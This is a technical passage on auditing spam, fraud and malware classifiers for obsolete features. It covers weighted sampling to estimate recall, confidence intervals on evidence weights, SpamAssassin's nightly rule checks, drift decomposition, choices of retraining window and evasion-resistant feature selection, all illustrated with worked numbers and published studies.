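Estimated recall is 7,000/10,000, or 70%, and precision is 7,000/8,000, or 87.5%. Without the weights, recall would seem to be 140/170, or 82%. The 95% confidence interval for recall is wide, roughly 62% to 78%, because the sample contains only 30 missed spam messages. Even so, the whole interval is well below the 95.9% estimated from user reports in the earlier example.

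Hotmail's rule of one message per user per day also gave messages unequal chances of selection. A message had a one-in-five chance if its recipient got 5 messages that day, and a one-in-a-hundred chance if the recipient got 100. An estimate for all mail would need to weight the two users' votes by 5 and 100.

### Letting some blocked payments through

At first, Stripe let through a random 5% of the payments that its fraud model would have blocked, then waited to see whether the cardholder disputed them. Manapat uses invented numbers to show how to estimate recall from this sample. Out of a million payments, the model scores 100,000 above the blocking threshold, and Stripe lets 5,000 of these through. If 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent, each stands for 20, so the model identified about 80,000 frauds. Another 10,000 frauds scored below the threshold. Recall is therefore 80,000/90,000, or 89%.

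Stripe uses the same weights in training, so a released payment counts 20 times as much as one the model would have allowed anyway. The new model learns from an approximation of all payments, including the types its predecessor blocked. Stripe can also use the data to test any number of new models or thresholds without running a separate live experiment for each.

If the system releases a uniform 5% of payments above the threshold, much of the cost comes from payments that are almost certainly fraudulent. Manapat therefore recommends releasing more payments just above the threshold and fewer at higher scores, down to perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 at the top. For each payment, the system records the score, the model's original decision, what actually happened and the probability of release, which is needed to calculate the weight later.

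This is an efficient way to choose a threshold, but it is less suited to finding obsolete cues. If a cue with a large weight has spread to honest customers, their payments get very high scores, and the system almost never releases such payments. The estimates are still right on average, but it could take a long time for even one of these customers to appear in the sample. Releasing a minimum share of payments at every score would reveal them sooner, but it would also let more fraud through.

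Payments are also not independent, because a fraudster may try the same card ten times in a row. Manapat solves this by making one random decision for each checkout session and releasing or blocking all its payments together.

### Release or review

The acceptable number of released items depends on the harm they do. Releasing ordinary spam does little harm. Fawcett notes that a spam message in the inbox causes only slight irritation, while losing a legitimate message can be critical. Releasing fraudulent payments costs money, and Manapat suggests agreeing on a monthly limit, such as $10,000. Releasing malware or a convincing phishing message could harm someone who never agreed to the experiment. In hospitals, Adam and colleagues think clinicians would not accept random decisions at all.

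An operator can instead draw the same random sample but keep the rejected items blocked while someone reviews them. Analysts can run suspected malware on an isolated computer. A mail provider can scan a blocked message for viruses and show the recipient only a summary, which is one of the options in the patent by Rounthwaite and colleagues. The weights are the same because they depend on how the operator selected the items, not on whether it released them. Review can also be faster than waiting two months for disputes.

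A reviewer gives only an opinion, while releasing the item can reveal the outcome. A fraud analyst who sees a foreign address and a large purchase may reject a payment for the same reasons as the model. The cardholder knows whether the payment was genuine, so asking the cardholder is better than asking a second analyst. Review is usually enough if the reviewer can check what makes the item harmful. If only the outcome can settle the question, the operator may need to release a few low-risk items or accept that the labels are uncertain.

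### When targets are rare

A random sample of accepted items contains few targets if targets are rare. If one delivered message in 1,000 is malicious, a random sample of 1,000 delivered messages has a 37% chance of containing none, and the estimated recall would then be 100%. To estimate the number of misses with a standard error of about 10%, the operator would need about 100 malicious messages in the sample, which means labeling about 100,000 messages.

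Sampling suspicious items at a higher rate finds more targets for the same effort, but the items sampled at low rates have large weights. When Stripe first tracked precision and recall over a rolling 90-day window, the estimates changed sharply whenever a payment with a release probability of one in 10,000 entered or left the window, because that single payment counted as 10,000.

Manapat measures the uncertainty by bootstrapping, drawing many new samples at random from the recorded data, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the figures each time. If the original sample happens to contain no high-weight payments, the new samples won't either, and the result will look more certain than it is.

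Another option is to cap the weights. This makes the estimate steadier but biases it, because a payment that should stand for 10,000 payments might count as only 500. For example, a legitimate payment that the model was sure was fraudulent would lose most of its influence.

More data also reduces variance. Egg (2025), in *Off-policy Evaluation for Payments at Adyen*, used inverse-probability weighting at another payment company to predict which adjustments to payment requests would get more of them authorised. The variance mostly disappeared after about a million transactions, and the estimates correlated above 0.8 with the results of live experiments. Egg also used a model to predict the outcomes, which usually reduces variance, but those estimates were negatively correlated with the live results.

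A smaller company can combine several months of samples, but it will notice changes later. Checking a single feature takes even more labels, because only some of the sampled targets contain it.

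## How to test each feature against fresh labels

With a labelled random sample of current items, an operator can audit a classifier one feature at a time:

1. Count how often the feature occurs in each class and compute its current evidence weight.
2. Put a confidence interval around that weight.
3. Compare the interval with the weight the classifier uses.
4. Test whether the feature still improves predictions when the other features are available.

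### Recomputing a weight

If a feature occurs in a of the n₁ labelled spam messages and b of the n₀ legitimate ones, then

evidence weight = ln [(a/n₁) / (b/n₀)]

standard error = √(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/b − 1/n₀)

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the weight. (If the operator sampled some items at higher rates than others, the counts need the inverse-probability weights described earlier, and the interval is usually wider.) The table shows the result for the invented word, with 1,000 labelled messages of each class per period.

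| Period | In spam | In legitimate mail | Evidence weight | 95% interval | Weight in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 200 | 10 | 3.00 | 2.37 to 3.62 | 3.00 |
| Later | 20 | 10 | 0.69 | −0.06 to 1.45 | 3.00 |
| Later still | 10 | 40 | −1.39 | −2.07 to −0.70 | 3.00 |

In the second period the interval excludes 3.00, so the stored weight is wrong. The interval also includes zero, so we can't tell from this sample whether the word is still evidence of spam. In the third period the whole interval is below zero, so the word has become evidence of legitimate mail.

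An interval that includes zero may only mean that the sample was small. To conclude that a feature carries almost no evidence, the operator needs a narrow interval close to zero, for example one that stays within a deciban (0.23) of zero.

The stored weight came from a sample too, so it could have been wrong from the start. To show that the feature has changed, the operator has to allow for the error in both samples. Between the first two periods the weight fell by 2.30, with a 95% interval of 1.32 to 3.28, so chance is very unlikely to explain the drop.

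Each period should cover at least one full cycle of any regular pattern in the data. In the airline data of Webb and colleagues, the inputs changed a lot from Friday to Saturday and again from Saturday to Sunday, but the first week as a whole hardly differed from the second. An auditor who compared a Friday with a Saturday would have mistaken the weekly timetable for a lasting change.

### How many labels an audit takes

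Suppose a cue's share of spam falls from p₁ to p₂. The number of labelled spam messages needed in each period to detect the fall is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. For a fall from 20% to 15%,

n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 ≈ 900

If spam makes up 10% of the mail, a plain random sample has to contain about 9,000 messages to include 900 spam messages.

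A fall from 20% to 15% lowers the evidence weight by only 0.29. Larger changes are much easier to detect, and about 45 spam messages per period are enough to detect the invented word's fall from 20% to 2%. Changes in rare cues are far harder to detect. A fall from 0.20% to 0.15% also lowers the weight by 0.29, but detecting it takes about 110,000 spam messages per period.

The legitimate sample matters just as much. If a cue spreads from 1% to 2% of legitimate mail, its weight falls by 0.69, more than twice as much as in the first example. Detecting the change takes about 2,300 legitimate messages per period, so an operator who labels mostly spam could miss it.

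### Features that overlap or depend on each other

Two features can each look valid even when one is redundant. Suppose "discount" and "pharmacy" always occur in the same messages because spammers use a template that contains both. Each word has a likelihood ratio of 20 and a weight of 3.0, but their combined weight should still be 3.0 because the second word adds no information. A filter that adds the weights gets 6.0 and overstates the odds of spam by a factor of 20. A developer could delete either word without losing accuracy.

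A feature that looks worthless alone can also be useful in combination with another. Suppose a bank's address appears as the sender of 100 out of 1,000 spam messages and 100 out of 1,000 legitimate ones, so its evidence weight is zero. A second feature records whether a message failed a check that the sender is genuine.

| Messages | Spam with the bank's address | Legitimate mail with the bank's address | Likelihood ratio |
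|---|---|---|---|
| Failed the check | 95 of 545 | 5 of 455 | 15.9 |
| Passed the check | 5 of 455 | 95 of 545 | 0.06 |
| All | 100 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 | 1 |

The bank's address is strong evidence of spam if the message failed the check and of legitimate mail if it passed. An audit that tests features one at a time would discard the address. A filter that only adds up separate weights can't use it either, unless the developer creates a combined feature such as "bank's address and failed check".

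For the fourth step of the audit, the developer therefore trains two versions of the classifier on part of the fresh labels, one with the feature and one without, and compares their errors on the rest. In logistic regression there is also a standard test. If L is the probability that a fitted model gives to the observed labels,

G = 2 × (ln L with the feature − ln L without it)

A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level for one added feature. If a feature is predictive only in combination with others, the larger model must include that combination for the test to detect it.

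Deleting a feature from the deployed classifier without retraining tests only whether the feature helps at its current weight. In the third period, the frozen filter would do better without the invented word, but a retrained filter would benefit from using it as evidence of legitimate mail.

### A stability score for thousands of features

Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026), in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, audit every feature of a malware detector at once and combine the results into one score. For each feature j they compute AUCⱼ, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious program has a higher value of the feature than a randomly chosen benign one, counting ties as half. The Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test gives a p-value, pⱼ, for the difference. The class-association indicator is then

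aⱼ = the sign of (2 AUCⱼ − 1) if pⱼ < 0.05, and 0 otherwise

It is +1 for a feature associated with malware, −1 for one associated with benign programs, and 0 if the test finds no reliable association. The researchers compute it on the current training data and again on the next batch. With d features, the stability score is

β = (1/d) Σ ( aⱼ,train × aⱼ,test − 1[ |aⱼ,train| + |aⱼ,test| = 1 ] )

where the term 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if not. A feature with the same significant association in both sets contributes +1. It contributes −1 if its association reverses, or if it is significant in only one of the two sets, and 0 if it is significant in neither. The score is therefore the share of features that kept their association minus the share that changed.

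The Windows data was EMBER, a public dataset with 2,381 features of 1.5 million files, which the researchers split by month. The Android data had 75,000 apps for training and 137,500 for testing, split into ten quarters from January 2020 to June 2022, and they kept the 10,000 most frequent features. (The paper dates the Android training apps to 2017–2021, which overlaps with the test period. If that is not a slip, the test was not fully time-ordered.)

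The correlation between β and the F1 score in each batch was 0.721 on the Windows data and 0.579 on the Android data. The comparison covered four ways of updating a random forest, including no updates and monthly or quarterly retraining on every new label. β therefore accounts for about half of the variation in F1 on the Windows data and a third on the Android data, and batches with similar β could still have quite different F1 scores.

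The correlations' p-values of 0.0002 are probably too low, because the points come from four update methods tested on the same batches and so are not independent. Changes in the class mix could also explain part of the correlation on the Windows data, where the share of malware varied from month to month. A batch with few files of one class gives fewer significant associations, which changes β, and the class mix also affects F1 directly.

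The 5% threshold also produces false associations. If none of the 2,381 Windows features were related to the class, the test would still find about 119 associations in each set by chance. Most would appear in only one of the two sets and count as changes, so β would average about −0.095 even though nothing had changed. The Bonferroni correction would prevent most of these false associations but require moderately more labelling. Detecting the fall from 20% to 15% would take about 3,000 labelled spam messages per period instead of about 900.

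As with drift tests, very large samples make trivial associations significant. If a batch contains 30,000 malicious and 30,000 benign files, a feature found in 50.8% of the malicious files and 50% of the benign ones is significant at the 5% level, although its evidence weight is only 0.016. Correcting for the number of tests does not solve this, so the audit also needs a minimum weight below which a feature doesn't count as evidence.

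Because significance depends on sample size, β can also misclassify individual features. A feature might occur in 2.5% of malicious apps and 2% of benign ones in every period. It would usually be significant in the 75,000 Android training apps but not in a quarterly batch of 13,750, so it would count as changed. Conversely, with 10,000 messages of each class, the invented word is significant in both of the first two periods and counts as stable, although its weight has fallen from 3.00 to 0.69. β is therefore more useful as an overall warning than for identifying which features are obsolete.

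Minnei and colleagues also tested how few new labels a detector needs for retraining. In active learning, a program chooses which new items an analyst should label. BADGE, the method that did best overall, favours items the detector is unsure about and avoids picking many similar ones. The table shows average F1 scores, in per cent, with the false-positive rate fixed at 1%.

| Detector | Never retrained | All new labels | 10%, chosen by BADGE | 10%, chosen at random | 1%, chosen by BADGE |
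|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, Android | 80.0 | 85.4 | 86.3 | 81.6 | 82.9 |
| Random forest, Android | 78.1 | 86.1 | 84.4 | 81.4 | 80.1 |
| Random forest, Windows | 66.3 | 91.4 | 90.3 | 86.5 | 78.3 |

Retraining on a well-chosen tenth of the labels came within two points of retraining on all of them, so the paper claims that labelling costs can fall by up to 90%. The saving applies only to new data, because the researchers used every label in the initial training set.

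Active learning alone achieved the saving at the 10% budget, although the abstract credits a combination of active learning and pseudo-labels, which are the detector's own confident verdicts used as training labels. Pseudo-labels helped mainly when analysts labelled less than 2% of new items. Used alone, they generally made the detector worse than not retraining it. On the Windows data, F1 was 66.3 without retraining and between 54.6 and 60.9 with pseudo-labels alone, depending on the method and the number of pseudo-labels.

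BADGE also doesn't reduce the number of labels needed for the audit, because the items it chooses are not a random sample. A feature's frequency among them can differ greatly from its frequency in all new items. An operator who uses active learning for retraining still needs a separate random sample to measure evidence weights.

### SpamAssassin's routine audit

SpamAssassin has tested its rules on fresh mail for many years. Volunteers sort their own mail into spam and legitimate messages, then run a program that applies the current rules. Apache SpamAssassin's *Nightly Mass-Check Runs* explains that they upload only a log with one line per message listing the rules it matched, so the mail stays private.

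A script described in Apache SpamAssassin's *Hit Frequencies* then calculates how much spam and how much legitimate mail each rule matches. Its main measure is

S/O = spam% / (spam% + legitimate%)

If L is the rule's likelihood ratio, S/O equals L / (L + 1). An S/O of 0.5 therefore means an evidence weight of zero, and an S/O of 0.95 means a likelihood ratio of 19 and a weight of 2.9. The page also describes S/O as the probability that a matching message is spam, which is true only if the two kinds of mail are equally common.

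The page's example has 2,614 spam messages and 3,703 legitimate ones. A blocklist rule, RCVD_IN_NJABL_SPAM, matched 66 of the spam messages (2.5249%) and one legitimate message (0.0270%), for an S/O of 0.989. The likelihood ratio is about 94, but its 95% interval runs from roughly 13 to 670, so the example doesn't establish that the true S/O is above 0.95.

The same rule had a score of only 0.64 points, while another blocklist rule with a lower likelihood ratio, 30, had a score of 1.10. SpamAssassin's scoring software fits the scores of all the rules together, so the first rule's score may be low because other blocklists contain the same addresses. The project also has a tool that measures how often two rules match the same messages, which helps developers find redundant rules.

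A spam rule should have an S/O of at least 0.95, match more than 0.25% of spam and match less than 1% of legitimate mail to enter the main ruleset, according to Apache SpamAssassin's *Rules Project*. The page calls these "ball-park figures", and Mason (2006), in *Bug 5174*, quotes code with a minimum hit rate of 0.02 instead of 0.25. Every night a script uses the previous day's figures to select which rules to publish. Rules eventually stop meeting the criteria, which Apache SpamAssassin's *Rule Life Cycle* attributes to a "normal attrition process".

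Rules in the core set don't have to pass this test, and a developer has to delete them by hand if they score badly for a long time. According to Apache SpamAssassin's *Rule Promotion and the sa-update Backend*, rules that query blocklists or other network services are always published unless a developer has marked them otherwise.

The audit can reveal a change of sign. One experimental rule, KHOP_FAKE_EBAY, looked for messages that falsely claimed to come from eBay. Its developer recorded the results in Apache SpamAssassin's *20 khop experimental*:

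| Date | Share of spam | Share of legitimate mail | Evidence weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2009 | 0.0684% | 0.0210% | 1.2 |
| February 2010 | 0.0017% | 0.0185% | −2.4 |
| May 2010 | 0.0095% | 0.0246% | −1.0 |

The change came almost entirely from spam, where the cue became much rarer. The February figure is only one spam message in about 59,000, so the exact weight is very uncertain, but the weight was still negative in May. The developer noted that the testing system ignored DKIM, a digital signature that helps show that mail comes from the domain it names. Some of the legitimate matches may therefore have been real eBay messages that a working filter would have recognised. An audit needs to run a feature under the same conditions as the deployed classifier.

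Apache SpamAssassin's *Cleaning a Mail Corpus* sets out the project's rules for the mail itself, which avoid several faults of service labels. The recipient has to check each message by hand, because nobody else knows what they signed up for. Volunteers may not rely on a spam filter alone or use spam reports from an internet provider's customers, some of whom report newsletters instead of unsubscribing. They should also include easily caught spam, so the sample is not limited to the filter's mistakes.

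The rule that spam should be no more than two months old, while legitimate mail can be up to six years old, can bias the audit. If a new phrase or mail format has recently spread equally through both classes, it will be more common in the spam sample simply because that sample is newer, so the audit would overstate the feature's value as evidence of spam. Pendlebury and colleagues' second rule for testing malware detectors, which requires both classes to come from the same dates, guards against this error.

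To find sorting mistakes, volunteers look at the spam with the lowest SpamAssassin scores and the legitimate mail with the highest. This check misses messages that both the volunteer and the filter got wrong. The volunteers are also a narrow group. An earlier procedure, described in Apache SpamAssassin's *Rescore Mass-Check*, used about a million messages from about 15 people. According to a proposal on the SpamAssassin wiki, the project lacked ordinary users and mail in many languages, especially Asian ones.

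The audit is still running. Apache SpamAssassin reports low to moderate activity, with version 4.0.2 released in August 2025 and rule updates continuing. But the audit depends on a steady supply of labels, and in April 2026 it ran short. Hardin explains in *Masscheck Rescore Failure Analysis and Proposed Fix* that the scoring program requires at least 100,000 legitimate messages but found only 66,682 because of one participant's scheduling problem. The program stopped, and the project published no rule updates, not even corrections unrelated to scores. Each rule has separate scores for use with and without network tests, such as blocklist queries, and the shortage affected only the scores used with them. Hardin proposed that in such a case the project should keep the old scores for use with network tests and still update the scores for use without them. A minimum sample size is sensible,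 but users' filters keep using old scores until enough mail arrives.

### Which features caused the errors

When a classifier has got worse, fresh labels can show which features contributed to its errors. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) applies SHAP to a model's loss, which measures how wrong a prediction was, instead of to its output. Each feature's share is the change in loss from giving the model that feature's value, averaged over every order in which the features could be added. The share is negative if the feature improved the prediction and positive if it made the prediction worse.

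The invented word shows how this differs from measuring validity. Suppose the rest of a message gives an even chance of spam, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Seeing the word raises the frozen filter's probability of spam from 50% to 95%. If the message is spam, the loss falls by 0.64. If it is legitimate, the loss rises by 2.35. On average, the word's contribution in such messages is

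- −0.50 at training, when 95% of messages with the word are spam
- +0.35 in the second period, when 67% are
- +1.75 in the third period, when 20% are

In the second period the word is still evidence of spam, but it already increases the loss because the filter gives it too much weight. A positive share of the loss therefore shows that the filter's current use of a feature is harmful, though the feature may still be useful.

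Lundberg and colleagues tested the method on a model that used 2,185 features to predict how long hospital procedures would take. Their data covered 147,000 procedures. They trained the model on the first year of data and simulated its use over the next three years. Two-thirds of the way through the data, they swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but the loss assigned to the room 6 feature changed sharply at that point.

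The method also revealed two previously unknown problems. Soon after the simulated deployment began, the loss from the general anaesthesia feature jumped because of a temporary fault in the electronic records. The second problem involved the feature for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It reduced the model's error at first, but gradually became less useful and eventually increased the error. The feature still described the same patients, but its relation to duration had changed because new technology and staff changes had altered how long a common treatment for the condition took.

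This model had fresh labels because the hospital learns the true duration as soon as a procedure ends. Many classifiers lack this advantage, and those for spam and malware would need labels from an audit sample. A loss caused by only one feature can also be attributed partly to features correlated with it.

*Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) proposes ways to check whether an explanation attributes a decline in performance to the right features. If shifts in those features caused the decline, moving them back towards their old values should restore performance in proportion to the share of the decline attributed to them. A second check removes the 5% of each item's features with the largest attributed shares, retrains the model, and measures how much of the decline remains. The first check suits inputs that have changed, such as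 a swapped room number, but would not expose a feature whose values look the same as before but now mean something different.

### Dividing a loss between input shift and concept shift

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide a drop in performance between changes in P(x) and changes in P(y|x). The two kinds of change can be compared only on inputs that occur in both the old and the new data. They therefore define a shared distribution that gives most weight to inputs common in both. If p(x) and q(x) are the old and new frequencies of an input, its share is proportional to

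p(x) q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

Suppose a spam filter handles plain messages and newsletters. Newsletters grow from 20% to 60% of mail, and the filter's error rate on them rises from 20% to 40%, while its error rate on plain messages stays at 5%. The shared mix is 64% plain messages and 36% newsletters. The method changes the mix and the error rates one at a time:

| Mix of mail | Error rates | Overall error | Increase | Cause |
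|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 8.0% | – | – |
| Shared | Old | 10.4% | 2.4 points | Input shift |
| Shared | New | 17.6% | 7.2 points | Concept shift |
| New | New | 26.0% | 8.4 points | Input shift |

The order of the steps affects the result. The last step added 8.4 points, but it would have added only 3.6 at the old error rates. The other 4.8 points arise because newsletters became harder to classify as well as more common. The method can therefore count part of the damage from an obsolete feature as input shift.

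With many features, there are too many possible inputs to list, so Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to tell old items from new ones. The items it classifies least confidently get the most weight. The method needs labels from the new data, but fewer than training a new model would require.

The researchers tested the method on US census data, using a model that predicts whether a person has a job. The model was trained on data from West Virginia that left out education. It was 70% accurate there but only 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to have more education, and the method attributed much of the drop to concept shift. When they retrained the model on West Virginia data that included education, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. In another test, a model trained only on people aged 25 or under did badly on the general population, and the method correctly identified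 unfamiliar inputs as the main cause. The researchers built these cases themselves, so they knew what had caused each drop in accuracy.

The method can use any chosen set of features in place of the whole input. Although it was not designed to single out one obsolete cue, an operator could apply it to one cue and measure how much of the loss comes from a change in that cue's relation to the errors. The choice of features matters because the same change can be input shift when the method uses the whole picture but concept shift when it uses only the cue, as with cows and green pasture.

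*Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) applies the same distinction to a recent model for tabular data, and *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration in Credit Risk Model* (2026) builds it into a sequence of checks for lending models.

Two other methods look for the features responsible. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, search for a small set of features that explains the difference between models of the old and new data. They use knockoffs, artificial copies that resemble the real features but have no relation of their own to the outcome. A real feature has to explain more than its copy to be selected, which limits the kind of false discoveries that a 5% threshold lets through. In their experiments, the method identified shifted features much more accurately than the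 alternatives and needed few samples from the new data.

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) looks for subgroups whose predictions have become much worse, then tests whether a shift in particular variables could explain the decline. The null hypothesis is that the shift does explain it, so the method flags a variable as potentially important when the test fails to reject that hypothesis. With few labels, the test rarely rejects it, so a long list of flagged variables may only mean that the sample was too small.

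### Neural networks without named features

A neural network that reads raw text or images has no list of features to audit, but its internal values can serve as features. A frozen network computes each value the same way in every period, so an operator can test the value's association with the class as Minnei and colleagues do for a malware feature. The same sample-size and multiple-testing problems apply. A single internal value may also not correspond to any property a person would recognise, and retraining can change what it measures.

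Cai and colleagues' decomposition analyzes all these values together. They compared two networks that classify land use from satellite images, trained on pictures from before 2013 and tested on pictures from 2016 onwards. One was trained in the ordinary way, and the other with DANN, a method that makes a network's internal values for old and new images hard to tell apart. DANN reduced the loss from input shift, but the loss from a changed relation between the internal values and the class was much larger, and the network was no more accurate on the new images. Internal values that look stable are therefore not evidence that a network's cues are still valid.

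An operator can also define a cue without inspecting the network, such as an urgent request in an e-mail, and label a random sample of messages for both the cue and the class. Suppose the network gives messages with urgent requests an average spam probability of 95%, but only 67% of them are spam. If its probabilities are accurate for other messages, it is probably relying too much on urgency or on something that accompanies it. Rewriting some of the messages to remove the urgency, while changing as little else as possible, would help distinguish the two. If the scores barely change, the network is relying on something else.

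These tests work only for cues that somebody has defined. The decomposition can show that the network's internal values now relate differently to the class because of a cue nobody has named, but people still have to examine the errors to find that cue.

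## What to do with a feature that has failed

Once an audit has found an obsolete feature, the operator can delete it, retrain the classifier on newer data, or switch to features that are harder to fake or less likely to change. Deleting the feature can change how well the rest of the classifier works, even though it seems the simplest option.

### Removing the feature

Useless features can stay in production systems for years. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google (2015) describe several reasons. Newer features can make an old one redundant without anyone noticing. Developers in a hurry may test a group of features together, find that the group helps, and keep all of them. Researchers also add features for tiny gains in accuracy. And if two features are correlated but only one is directly connected to the outcome, many learning methods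 credit both equally or pick the wrong one.

Obsolete features left in a model can do sudden damage. Sculley and colleagues imagine a company that introduces new product numbers and gives its model both the old and the new ones. The model keeps using the old numbers for some products. A year later someone deletes the code that fills them in, and the model loses a feature it still relies on.

Sculley and colleagues recommend finding such features by regularly removing each feature in turn and testing the model without it. The results can mislead when features overlap, as "discount" and "pharmacy" do, because a filter may stay accurate without either word but not without both. The developer has to remove one and run the test again.

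Deleting a word from a filter like Graham's leaves the other weights correct, but in a classifier that fits all its weights together, deleting one feature can make the other weights wrong. Sculley and colleagues call this problem "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose a classifier has split a weight of 3.0 equally between "discount" and "pharmacy". If the developer deletes "pharmacy" without retraining, a message that contains both words gets only 1.5 from them when it should still get 3.0. Retraining would give "discount" the full 3.0.

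A classifier with fewer features can also be easier to evade. Suppose a spam message contains two such pairs of words, each word has a weight of 1.5, and the filter flags scores above 2.2. The spammer has to remove three words to get through. If the developer keeps one word from each pair and retrains, removing two is enough. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2020) cites several studies in which reducing the number of features made evasion easier, even when accuracy on unaltered items hardly changed.

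### Retraining on newer data

Retraining corrects the weights of all features at once, but the developer must decide how far back the training data should go. Suppose an operator labels 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate messages every month. Three months ago, the percentage of spam messages containing the invented word fell from 20% to 2%, while the percentage of legitimate messages containing it stayed at 1%. Its true weight is now 0.69.

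| Training window | Share of spam with the word | Estimated weight | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 15.5% | 2.74 | 2.56 to 2.92 |
| 3 months | 2% | 0.69 | 0.26 to 1.13 |
| 1 month | 2% | 0.69 | −0.06 to 1.45 |

The longest window gives a precise estimate that is badly wrong. The shortest gives one that is right on average but too uncertain to show whether the word is evidence at all. Three months works best here only because the word changed three months ago. For a rare cue that hasn't changed, 12 months would be better. A word-counting filter could use a different window for each word, but a classifier that fits its weights together usually learns all of them from the same items.

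In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) assembled five datasets to measure how models' performance changes over time. The table compares ordinary training, which mixes all the earlier years, with fine-tuning in date order, which gives the latest years more influence. Figures are accuracy in per cent, except those for hospital deaths, which are AUROC.

| Task | Ordinary training, tested on the same years | Ordinary training, tested on later years | Fine-tuning, tested on later years |
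|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of a research paper, from its title | 53.8 | 45.9 | 50.3 |
| Gender, from yearbook photographs | 98.0 | 79.5 | 82.0 |
| Readmission to hospital | 73.0 | 61.3 | 62.2 |
| News topic, from headlines | 79.4 | 70.4 | 69.6 |
| Land use, from satellite pictures | 58.1 | 54.1 | 44.3 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 63.4 |

Favouring recent data clearly helped with paper titles and hurt with satellite pictures. The other differences are less certain. For hospital deaths, for example, the results of ordinary training had a standard deviation of 9 points between runs. No single window of data suits every task, so a developer has to test several on past data, choosing among them at each date using only the information available then.

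The harm from delaying retraining also varies. In *Temporal Generalization*, Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) compared a news-summarising model trained once with one that received newer data. The stale model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 30% higher in later months. More frequent retraining requires more labels, although methods that choose which items to label can reduce the number needed.

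Retraining can also make a classifier lose information it may need again. Sanghani and Kotecha (2018), in *Incremental personalized E-mail spam filter using novel TFDCR feature selection*, distinguish spam that appears once, spam that keeps coming, and spam that returns after an interval. A three-month training window would drop December's "christmas" spam by the following spring, so the filter would have to learn it again the next winter. Old tactics never entirely disappeared from the spam archive that Guerra and colleagues studied.

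One remedy is to keep some older examples of both classes in the training data, although they pull the weights back towards their old values. Another is to test each retrained version on a separate set of dated messages to see which old tactics it no longer catches.

Retraining with a fixed list of features has the opposite problem, because the filter can't learn a word that is not on the list. Sanghani and Kotecha's filter adds new words before each update. It builds its first list by scoring every word as

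|occurrences in spam − occurrences in legitimate mail| × ratio

The ratio is the larger of the word's two message frequencies divided by the smaller, so for a spam word it is the likelihood ratio. The first factor favours common words, so a word must be both frequent and informative to score well. A related measure then selects new words from incoming mail.

### Choosing features that are hard to fake

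Retraining repairs a cue's weight only after opponents have changed their behaviour. Zhang and colleagues instead try to choose features that will make evasion difficult from the start. Their method looks for the set of features θ that maximises

G(θ) + λ S(θ)

G is the classifier's accuracy on unaltered items. S is the smallest number of changes that would get a malicious item past the classifier, averaged over malicious items. The developer chooses λ, the weight given to S. In the spam version, a program starts with no features, tries adding each candidate in turn, simulates attacks on the resulting classifiers, and keeps the candidate with the best total of G and weighted S. It repeats this until it has enough features.

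The researchers tested the method on a public e-mail collection from 2007, with 500 candidate words and a linear SVM. They set λ at 0.5 to limit the loss of recall on unaltered spam to one percentage point. Simulated spammers could change up to 20 words in each message. Some knew the classifier exactly, while others practised on a substitute they had trained on 500 messages.

With the threshold set to flag 1% of legitimate mail, the method did about as well as ordinary feature selection on unaltered spam, and its recall on altered spam was always significantly higher. But the filter still wasn't secure, because even a spammer who had only the substitute, but knew which words the filter used, could get through almost every time by changing 20 words.

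S also counts every change equally, so removing the link to a spammer's shop counts the same as removing a sales word. A developer could weight each change by how much it would burden the spammer, as Hardt and colleagues did for online reviews, but would have to estimate those burdens and revise the estimates when technology changes. The experiment also split the messages at random instead of by date, so it measured resistance to simulated attacks, not how well the filter would work on later messages.

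A second test used PDF files, where attackers can easily add objects but can't easily remove them without corrupting the file. The method mainly chose features with higher values in malicious files, because attackers can't easily lower those values. Recall under attack improved in most cases, though the results varied more than they did for spam.

The method needs a lot of computing because choosing 100 words out of 500 means training and attacking about 45,000 classifiers, or five times as many with the researchers' cross-validation. They checked whether a simpler measure, the evenness of a classifier's weights, could replace the simulated attacks. Across 200 linear classifiers, evenness had almost no correlation with how hard a classifier was to evade. It is therefore not a dependable sign of a secure classifier, although it did make evasion harder in the earlier spam experiments.

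### Learning features that stay stable

Some methods try to learn stable features from the training data itself. In invariant learning, the developer divides the data into periods, and the training process penalises features whose relation to the class differs between them. If φ(x) is the model's internal representation of an item, the aim is that for any two periods e and e′,

E[y | φ(x), e] = E[y | φ(x), e′]

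Two items with the same representation should thus have the same chance of belonging to the target class, whichever period they come from.

Data from the training periods can show only changes that happened during those periods. SpamAssassin's rule against dates in 2010 or later, for example, would have looked stable in any mail collected before 2010.

Yao and colleagues tested 13 training methods, including several kinds of invariant learning, and none was consistently better than ordinary training. One invariant method, CORAL-T, raised the AUROC for predicting hospital deaths from 72.9 to 78.0 but lowered accuracy in classifying paper titles from 45.9% to 42.3%.

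Later tests have mostly supported this. Madaan and colleagues found no method that consistently beat using the most recent model. They also tried to extrapolate by moving the model's parameters further in the direction of their latest change. Even when they used future data to find the best step size for news summaries, it was often small or negative (a negative step moves the parameters backwards). If a cue's weight fell last month, it will not necessarily fall again next month.

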